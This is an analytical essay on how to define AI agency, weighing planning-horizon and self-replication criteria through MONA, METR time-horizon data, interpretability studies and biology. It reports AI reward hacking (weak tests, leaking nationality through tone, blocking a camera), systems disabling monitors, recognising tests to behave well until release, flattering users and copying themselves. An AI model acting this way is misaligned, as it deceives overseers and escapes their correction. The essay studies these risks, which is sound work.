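If long horizons make AI systems dangerous, one response is to train systems to be short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *MONA*. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were particularly concerned with hacks that require at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

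Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces actions that lead to high rewards later, so it can teach a system to prepare a hack in advance. Myopic optimisation counts only the reward for the present action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A system trained this way might never learn to do anything useful that takes time, so Farquhar and colleagues added a second reward. An overseer predicts how much each action will help later and rewards the system based on that prediction, without waiting to see what happens. The method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

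They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its programs scored well on those tests and badly on a better set that it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.
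- **Loan applications.** A language model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances less favourably than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
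- **Blocking a camera.** On a small grid, the system had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. By first pushing a box in front of the camera, the system could score with two boxes.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the camera task from DeepMind's released data. Under ordinary training, a neural network hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did what its designers intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons on this task. Longer ones made hacking more likely but helped the system complete the task when the overseer's predictions were poor.

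These results support the idea that a training objective's horizon affects how a system behaves, but the settings were simple and MONA relies on a good overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the system never hacked the reward, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures mainly to too little training.

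### When one step contains the whole future

In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the result, rather than the overseer's prediction, determined the approval for the first step. The model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality, even though its training objective still covered only one step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must not depend on what actually happens. If an overseer played out the whole task and calculated approval from the final rewards as ordinary training does, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

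This causes a problem for the horizon criterion. Over its three remaining hours, the cleaning robot could expect 1.24 clean rooms if it cleaned straight away and 2 if it recharged first. Someone could assign these numbers to the two actions as scores and build a second robot that picks the action with the higher score. The second robot maximises a one-step score, but in that situation it does exactly what a three-hour planner would do.

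Any system that maximises expected utility over many steps can likewise be described as maximising over one step, since each action's long-term value can serve as its immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's work implies that an observer can't tell from behaviour how many steps a system maximises over without first fixing the utility function.

### The case for singling out long horizons

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long planning horizons give AI systems a reason to escape human control. A very capable system trained to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they might withhold that reward. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to *long-term planning agents* in general.

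A system's planning horizon, set here by the discount factor γ, can determine whether it disables a monitor. Suppose that disabling the monitor reduces the system's reward by 1 unit now and increases it by 3 units two steps later. Disabling it increases the system's total discounted reward only if γ exceeds about 0.58. With γ = 0, the system would disable the monitor only if doing so increased its immediate reward.

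Michael Cohen discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent in an interview for the Center for AI Policy's podcast. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Cohen and colleagues would ban developers from building sufficiently capable systems of this kind. They think safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. Cohen explained that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until its release.

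Cohen has also proposed a short-horizon alternative called Boxed Myopic AI. The system talks to a person in a sealed room, and only rewards from the current episode count. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The system might understand how its advice would affect the outside world, but those effects could not change its reward. Cohen admits that the system would be inconvenient for some uses.

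The argument gives a good reason to treat a long horizon as a risk factor, but it doesn't show that a long horizon is part of being an agent. If it were, the phrase "long-term planning agent" would be redundant. The definition also leaves "long" unspecified and depends on what the designers intended, so a system that learned to plan by accident might fall outside it. For enforcement, Cohen suggested looking for dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources needed to train a system that has them, not measuring the horizon itself. He was not optimistic that anyone could draw a tight boundary around the dangerous systems.

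### Limiting how long a system acts alone

Osogami argues that a limit on training computation would miss agents that gain much of their ability from computation while they run, for example by searching through possible plans. He would instead limit how many actions a system may take without human intervention. If there is good evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very little risk, a system may take T actions in a row before it has to stop or consult a person. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the system can take, how they count them, what limit they propose and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe.

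The number of actions a system takes is easier to check than its planning horizon, because a log can record actions but not how far ahead the system looked. Osogami also points out that we can observe an agent's actions but not the full state of the world it operates in. But the number of actions can differ greatly from the planning horizon. A welding arm may make ten thousand movements without planning any of them, while a language model can write a ten-year business plan in one action.

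The number of steps also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as requests to other software, but not individual pieces of text. A developer could still reduce the count by putting fifty commands into one script. Osogami says an agent isn't ready for release if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Taken strictly, this rule would block the release of any coding agent that can run whatever commands it writes.

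Another weakness is the step from T − 1 actions to T. A system might spend 99 harmless actions collecting passwords and use the hundredth to empty a bank account. Evidence about sequences of 99 actions would not show this danger unless evaluators noticed what the system was preparing to do. Osogami presents the rule as a starting point and accepts that longer sequences are not always more dangerous.

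Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, also want regulators to limit agency directly, but they would measure it by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals, without using a planning horizon.

### Any cut-off is partly arbitrary

The theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues about next-step goals somewhat supports a cut-off at more than one step, but no comparable result favours ten steps over nine, or a month over three weeks. Osogami likewise calls computing thresholds such as 10²⁵ operations arbitrary. His own limit rises as evidence accumulates instead of being fixed in advance, but regulators would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

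An arbitrary cut-off is harder to defend in a definition of agency than in law, where it can be useful, as speed limits are. A system with a planning horizon of 31 days would count as an agent, while one with a horizon of 30 days would not. Reporting the horizon as a quantity, in seconds as well as steps, would avoid the need for a cut-off. Chan and colleagues' *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* similarly treats long-term planning as one of several characteristics that make a system more agentic.

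### One-step maximisers can be dangerous

A short horizon does not make a system safe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. A chatbot that is rewarded for pleasing users can learn to flatter them, which takes only a single reply. A short-horizon system also has an incentive to mislead its overseer about its current action.

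The size of a step also matters. If one step can include writing and sending a large batch of fraudulent emails, a system can do serious harm without planning beyond that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps safely smaller than any single action that could have an unacceptable effect. They warn that this limit may be severe and uncertain for systems far more capable than people. They also note that a system might pursue longer schemes for reasons unrelated to its myopic training, such as a character its developers instilled.

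These cases count against using the horizon criterion to decide which systems need safety rules. They are a weaker objection to it as a definition of agency, because many dangerous things are not agents.

### Animals with short horizons

Rosati and Hare (2013), in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, gave 23 chimpanzees and 15 bonobos a choice between one piece of fruit immediately and three after a delay, almost the same choice as in the γ example. Chimpanzees chose to wait 64 per cent of the time when the delay was one minute and 55 per cent when it was two. For bonobos, the figures were 55 and 47 per cent.

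Both species were close to evenly split at two minutes. If that means they valued the options equally, and each minute is a step, then 3γ² is about 1, so γ is about 0.58 and the effective horizon is about 2.4 minutes. This estimate is rough, because the same γ would make three pieces after one minute worth 1.7 pieces now, but the bonobos chose them only slightly more than half the time.

Other animals wait even less time. According to innovations-report's *Primates and patience*, cotton-top tamarins waited about eight seconds for a larger portion of food. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots in a delay of gratification task* reports average maximum waits of about 29 seconds for African grey parrots and 8 seconds for blue-throated macaws. An animal may plan further ahead than it can resist food, so these figures probably understate how far ahead it can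 plan. Even so, a definition requiring a horizon of months would exclude most or all of these animals. Poole and Mackworth think it plausible that a dog doesn't act for goals a few months away, but they still call it an agent.

The lower cut-off of more than one step doesn't exclude tamarins or parrots, because eight seconds is long enough for many movements. *E. coli* is a harder case, because the way it swims and tumbles looks more like a greedy rule than a plan. If even simple precursors of cells are agents, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, then planning over more than one step can't be necessary for agency.

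## What do tests show about planning in present AI systems?

AI systems can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person days, and researchers have found a few neural networks that represent future steps and use them to choose the current one. Neither finding shows that a system maximises expected utility over several steps. The best-known measurement, METR's time horizon, measures task length, and a system can complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes.

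### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. The first version used 170 tasks, and METR (2026) later expanded the set to 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

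1. **Time people on each task.** Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
2. **Run the AI.** METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which it may have cheated.
3. **Fit a curve** that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.
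4. **Find the length** at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's length. The number α reflects how capable the system is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose that β is 0.6 and the horizon is two hours. The system then succeeds on 65 per cent of one-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon is only about 24 minutes.

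AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's contractors came to each task with little background, much like new hires.

### From four minutes to a working week

Nguyen and Fithian report a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, and METR reports about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Levine puts the longest horizon at about 16 hours as of May 2026. That month, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

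Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

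The estimates became less certain as the horizons grew. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) pointed out that no task was longer than 30 hours and that the intervals often spanned a factor of two in each direction. METR also reported that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, even using 38 of its hardest software tasks.

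The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

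The trend in time horizons does not reflect a steady rise in task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

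### Longer tasks without deeper planning

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability r, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is rⁿ. It falls to one half when

n = log 0.5 / log r

A system that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes half of all 69-step tasks. Raising its reliability to 99.9 per cent lets it complete half of all 693-step tasks, which are ten times as long, but it may still be working through a list of instructions one line at a time.

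The extra reliability doesn't have to come from foresight either. A system that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps could check its work after each step and repair nine out of ten mistakes. This would cut its failure rate to 0.1 per cent, the rate required in the calculation, without any lookahead.

METR tries to exclude long tasks that are just many short ones. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem. An AI system would have to remember what it had already tried, but it could still do the task by choosing one sensible fix at a time.

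The calculation shows that reliability alone could lengthen a time horizon, but it doesn't show that reliability explains the increase so far. If mistakes were independent, a system with an even chance on some task would get the same result in all six runs only about 3 per cent of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Across all the systems that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs gave the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the fitted curve.

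The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons supports the same conclusion. If a system were equally reliable at every step, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were about 5 hours at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, so the second was less than a tenth of the first. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given system. On the tasks it fails, the system might lack planning ability, but it might equally lack knowledge of some obscure piece of software.

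METR's newer tasks require more judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On an earlier open-ended research task, Claude Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on, and METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Choosing a research direction well requires judging what will prove valuable later, so such tasks come closer to testing foresight. But a model can also fail them because it has poor taste or misunderstands what the researchers want.

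### Looking for lookahead inside networks

A more direct approach is to examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact from the activations. If a probe can predict which move a chess network will make later in the game, the network may be looking ahead.

But the correlation alone doesn't establish this. The position on the board largely determines which later moves are good, so the activations could contain that information without the network using it. A powerful enough probe might even compute the later move itself. An *intervention* can test whether the network uses the information. The researcher keeps the board the same, alters the part of the activations that seems to represent the later move, and checks whether the network now makes the move that fits the altered plan. If it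 does, the representation helps to determine its choice. The researcher must predict a specific move, because damaging almost any part of a network can change its output.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without the engine's tree search. The network has a separate set of activations for each square. They replaced the activations on single squares with those from a slightly altered position. In some positions, replacing the activations on squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of present move. They also found parts of the network that pass information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead (the player's next move after the opponent's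 reply) with 92 per cent accuracy.

That figure applies only to positions where the network found a single best line of play, so it doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. It does show that a network can compute future moves while reacting only to the current position, which is how Orseau and colleagues described AlphaGo's policy network.

**Sokoban** is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning algorithm built in. They used probes to read two things from the network for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave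 it. Together, these directions formed a map of the network's planned route. Bush and colleagues could alter this map to steer the player onto a longer route that it would not otherwise have taken.

A related network, with only 1.29 million weights, sometimes walks in circles before it starts pushing boxes. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) found that the circling gives it extra time to compute on hard levels. Here too, researchers could control the network's later actions by editing its internal state. This is strong evidence of lookahead because the probes, the interventions and the benefit from extra computing time all support the same conclusion, though the network is tiny and was trained on one game.

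**Language models.** In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". They found that before the model began writing the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end it. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation, it ended with "habit". When they added a representation of "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme, so the planned ending had shaped the words before it.

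The model looked ahead even though it was trained to predict the next piece of text, but only by a single line of verse. That is less than one step if each step is a command or a task. Anthropic's method gave its researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so failing to find a plan with it is weak evidence that there isn't one.

A language model in a harness may also write down its plan. An observer can then read the plan, or edit it and see whether the model's next commands change. This works less well as models improve because, as Levine notes, newer models can increasingly reason without writing out their thoughts.

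### Separating ability from pursuit

A system may be able to plan and still not use that ability for the goal it has been given. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately. They objected that earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues' comparison with random behaviour, mix up how hard a system tries with how able it is. Their score is

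GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the system's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the system would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means that it did so, even if it did the task badly.

The difficulty is finding R_able. In their simplest task, a language model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, choosing from up to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so it needs several to be confident. Everitt and colleagues proceed as follows:

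1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record how far out it is.
2. Simulate a builder who makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of this builder's towers is R_able.
3. Ask the model to do the whole task, and record the heights of its towers.

Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose the simulated builder averages 17.4 and the model averages 16.2. The model's score is then (16.2 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured just as badly in step 1 would have a lower R_able, so its lack of skill would not lower its score.

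Harder tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of them, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted with an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. None clearly reached full goal-directedness on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

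Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and on a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained below the level its abilities allowed.

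The method works only if the model can identify how the smaller tasks fit together. Otherwise, an inability to plan would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four main tasks the researchers had to hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best. A test that depends on such hints can't also measure how well a model plans. The models tested are now old, and the experiment left out models trained to reason at length because they tended to invent the environment's replies.

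The score measures only a model's pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score may also mean that the model has a different goal. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model with that goal might be right to stop measuring early.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. The researchers first checked what a language-model agent could do, then changed its environment in ways that did not make the task harder (mirroring a map would be one such change). The agent coped with these changes and with having to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour, and a system that recognised the stated goal and aimed at it should have ignored them. The researchers also used probes to test whether the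 agent's activations contained information about the goal before and after it reasoned. As with chess, finding such information would not by itself show that the agent used it.

### The missing test of expected utility

The interventions on activations give evidence about whether a system plans "several steps" ahead, as in the horizon criterion, and Everitt and colleagues' score gives evidence about whether it pursues a given goal. METR's time horizon measures how often a system succeeds. Success can depend on both planning ahead and pursuing the goal, but it doesn't establish either. None of these tests shows whether a system weighs later outcomes by their probabilities, as *expected* utility requires.

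The cleaning robot, with its three hours left and its low battery, suggests how to test this. An observer could vary the risk that it goes flat after each room, which has been 80 per cent so far. If the risk is x, cleaning straight away gives an expected 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² rooms, and recharging first gives 2. The two are equal when x is about 38 per cent. Robots that choose in different ways would therefore behave differently as the risk changes:

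- A robot that maximises the expected number of rooms over three hours recharges first if the risk is above 38 per cent.
- A robot that plans three hours ahead but treats the most likely outcome as certain recharges first only if the risk is above 50 per cent.
- A robot that maximises expected rooms over just two hours never recharges first unless it is certain to go flat.

At a risk of 45 per cent, only the first robot would recharge. An observer could give a language-model agent a similar choice, in a setting where it learned the risk from experience instead of recognising a textbook problem. The observer would still need to know the agent's goal to interpret the result, because a robot that cared more about the third room than the first two might also switch at 50 per cent. A robot could also have learned the right switching point as a habit, so to show that it looked ahead, researchers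 would have to find the future steps in its activations and change its choice by altering them.

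## Must an agent be able to copy itself?

Many systems act and plan without being able to copy themselves, so self-replication is probably not necessary for agency. The best case for requiring it comes from biology, where almost everything that acts for itself descends from things that reproduced. For an AI system that plans, copying itself is often one way to reach some other goal. Self-copying matters mainly because copies make a system harder to stop.

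### Kauffman's definition

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) proposed that an autonomous agent, a physical system that can act on its own behalf, must be able to reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. He began with the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. People say that it is going to get food, although it is only a physical system, and physics describes what happens rather than what anyone does.

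A work cycle uses energy to do something and then returns the machine to its starting state, so that it can do the same thing again. Kauffman's example is a cylinder of hot, compressed gas with a piston:

1. Hold the cylinder against something hot. The gas expands and pushes the piston out.
2. Move the cylinder away from the heat. The gas goes on expanding and cools.
3. Hold the cylinder against something cold and push the piston back in. The gas stays cool because heat flows out of it.
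4. Move the cylinder away from the cold and keep pushing. The gas heats up to its original temperature, and the cycle can start again.

The gas expands on its own, but something has to push the piston back and move the cylinder at the right moments. In a real engine, gears do this. A bacterium performs work cycles when it spins its tail to swim.

Kauffman also described an imaginary chemical agent in which a short strand of DNA joins two shorter pieces into a copy of itself, and a light-powered chemical motor drives this reaction further than it would otherwise go. Researchers had already made self-copying molecules and molecular motors, but had not combined them.

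The definition excludes refrigerators, which run a work cycle but don't reproduce. It also excludes computer worms, which copy themselves but run no work cycle, unless an observer counts the computer's hardware as part of the worm.

Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton later extended the definition, as Kauffman, Logan and colleagues (2006) explain in *Propagating Organization*. The extended version has five conditions, which Kauffman and Clayton considered necessary, and probably sufficient together, for calling something in biology an agent:

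- It reproduces *autocatalytically*, meaning that its own parts help to make more of the same parts.
- It carries out work cycles.
- A boundary separates each individual from its surroundings.
- It does work to build structures, such as membranes and enzymes, that channel energy into further work.
- It has evolved to tell food from poison and to choose at least one action in response, such as whether to flee.

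The last condition resembles the policy criterion, but none of the five requires planning over several steps. *E. coli* meets all five, while a language model in a harness meets few, if any. Kauffman's agents are therefore very different from the systems most AI researchers have in mind.

Kauffman called his definition tentative and, in *What Is Your Question?* (2002), admitted that he was not sure of it. He also held that definitions are useful or useless rather than true or false. On that view, a counterexample can't refute his definition, but it can show that the definition is of little use for some purpose. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, a review of theories of biological agency, Ball (2023) finds such approaches too abstract to explain much about how living things set their own goals.

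### The argument from natural selection

Natural selection gives another reason to connect copying with agency. Suppose 1,000 programs are running on a network. One copies itself every day, as does each of its copies, while the other 999 just keep running. After 10 days there are 1,024 copying programs, just over half the total. After 20 days there are more than a million, or 99.9 per cent. If the copies vary slightly and pass on their differences, any feature that helps a program spread or avoid deletion will become more common. The programs may end up acting to keep themselves going even though nobody designed them to.

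*The Selfish Machine* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who predicted that natural selection would favour AI systems "that prioritize their own survival above all else" if developers programmed them incorrectly.

The argument depends on variation, which digital copying may not supply. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model that copies its file of weights makes a perfect copy. Its copies could still outnumber its rivals, as in the example, but they would never develop a new trait. Selection also tends to favour accurate copying, and a language model can reach perfect accuracy, which organisms never do.

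It also matters who does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which tends to produce flattery rather than a desire for control. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. The argument is much stronger for ecosystems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) mathematically models an intermediate case, in which AI systems need human co-operation to reproduce and selection can favour a mixture of serving people and serving themselves.

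Selection might not require copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian change even if none of its members reproduce. If so, selection could favour systems that last, whether or not they multiply.

Even a sound version of the argument would explain how agents can arise, not what makes something an agent. If engineers built a machine with the same behavior and internal workings as an evolved agent, its lack of ancestors would be a strange reason to deny that it was an agent.

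### Biological agency in machines

*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) extends Kauffman's idea to digital systems. Hossaini contrasts viruses, which are inert outside a living cell, with bacteria, which take in energy and change their surroundings. Present AI systems pursue goals that people give them and so lack agency in this biological sense. Hossaini worries that someone will build a "biodigital agent", a machine that obtains its own energy and reproduces. Such a machine could do widespread harm with very little intelligence, much as an invasive species does.

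Hossaini proposes engineering standards to stop machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of digital networks to detect any agents that emerge. An audit has the advantage of measuring something physical. But a program that copied itself onto a rented server would use electricity in the same way as every other program there. The audit might reveal unexplained computing, but it could not show whether an agent was responsible.

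Hossaini also says that a biological agent's first task is to maintain itself. Reproduction is therefore secondary in this account, and computer viruses are a borderline case because they reproduce without maintaining themselves.

### Sterile animals

A mule is normally sterile, but it is hard to deny that it acts. *Comparing and Contrasting Knowledge on Mules and Hinnies* describes an experiment in which horses, donkeys and mules had to find their way around an obstacle. The mules were the fastest, so if the horses and donkeys were agents, the mules were too.

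Worker ants are another example. They typically find food, maintain the nest and look after the young, although in most species they still have working ovaries, according to *Worker reproduction of the invasive yellow crazy ant Anoplolepis gracilipes*. But Idogawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) studied a species whose workers are completely sterile in *Comprehensive analysis of male-free reproduction in Monomorium triviale*.

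Biologists have long debated mules because they are a problem for definitions of life that require reproduction. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* (Chodasewicz, 2013) reviews several replies, and a defender of the replication criterion could adapt each of them.

Bernard Korzeniewski compares a mule to a broken television that does everything except show a picture. By analogy, a mule would be a defective agent. Chodasewicz objects that a definition defended in this way no longer holds without exceptions. The comparison works even less well for ants, since nothing has gone wrong with a sterile worker ant.

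Tibor Gánti holds that reproduction is necessary for the living world to survive but not for an individual to be alive. If the same distinction applies to agency, an individual agent does not have to be able to copy itself.

Chodasewicz answers that evolution is a property of populations, and that a mule is alive because it maintains itself and carries genes from a population that can evolve. The ants fit this answer well. Queens of *Monomorium triviale* produce daughters without mating, and in genetic tests, mothers and daughters had identical genotypes, so a worker that feeds her sisters is helping to copy her own genes.

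This is the best reply for biology, but it would make the criterion awkward for testing AI products. To decide whether a system was an agent, an observer would have to find out what related systems could do. A language model with no means of copying itself might count as an agent because another company had given the same model access to its own weights.

A defender could instead apply the criterion to an animal's cells. Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, says that his definition fits all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases", and most of a mule's tissues contain cells that can divide, so the mule may be a community of agents. But Ball's review opens with a film of a human neutrophil, a kind of white blood cell, chasing a bacterium through red blood cells and engulfing it. Mature neutrophils don't divide, so this cell fails the criterion even though it looks as purposeful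 as any bacterium.

### Chess engines and worms

A chess engine can search many moves ahead, but it can't copy itself. The population reply doesn't help here, because although people have made millions of copies of chess programs, none of them copies itself.

Defenders of the replication criterion can answer that a chess engine is not an agent, because winning matters to its users and not to the engine. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) takes this position about AI systems in general, on the grounds that an organism's main goal is to stay alive and machines have no such drive. The position is consistent, but it doesn't support the criterion, because an engine with no stake in its own survival would not gain one from an added command that copies its files to another computer.

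A simple computer worm copies itself without planning anything. Under the three-part definition, copying is not enough for agency. The worm meets the replication criterion but fails the horizon criterion, so it is not an agent. That seems right, but a definition without the replication criterion would also exclude the worm.

### Lasting is not the same as multiplying

Much of the argument for the replication criterion supports a self-maintenance criterion instead. A system can maintain itself without replicating. *Emergence Explained* gives the example of hurricanes, which sustain themselves for days without reproducing.

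Ball says a typical definition of an agent is something that contributes to its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself. Neither this definition nor the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed mention offspring. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on autonomous language-model agents, similarly defines lifelike autonomy as acting in a way that contributes to one's own continued existence.

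Engineers can test separately whether a machine maintains itself and whether it reproduces. *Dalek* (2026) gives operational definitions of both for a machine that builds software from a description. The machine maintains itself if it uses its own means of construction to correct a departure from a target set before the repair. It reproduces if its offspring has the same description as the parent and can reproduce again. One demonstration showed that the machine can do both even when the choice of what to change comes from outside it.

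Some researchers do not require self-maintenance either. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) distinguishes systems that build themselves from systems that only behave autonomously, such as self-driving cars and a Mars rover, and says that "agency" usually refers to the behaviour. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, do tie biological agency to self-maintenance, but think it begins only when an organism adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. That condition is closer to the planning-horizon criterion than to self-replication.

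### Ability, tendency and initiative

The replication criterion requires that a system "can start the copying or deployment of itself". An observer could interpret this in three ways:

| Property | How to test for it | A system that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Tell the system to copy itself, give it the access it needs, and check that the copy works | A coding agent that can read its own weights and rent a server |
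| Tendency | Watch it do its normal work many times and count the copies | A backup program that copies itself every night |
| Initiative | Give it a goal that doesn't mention copying, leave the means available, and see what it does | An agent that starts a second copy because the first is too slow |

The backup program has a strong tendency to copy itself but shows no initiative, because it only follows a schedule. An agent with initiative might copy itself only once a year, when copying happened to be useful. The worm is harder to classify because nobody tells it to copy itself once it is loose, but its author wrote that instruction into it.

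Hintze found that five of nine leading AI models, when asked, wrote a working program that trained a tiny language model to reproduce itself. This doesn't show that any of the five could copy itself, or would start such a program without being asked.

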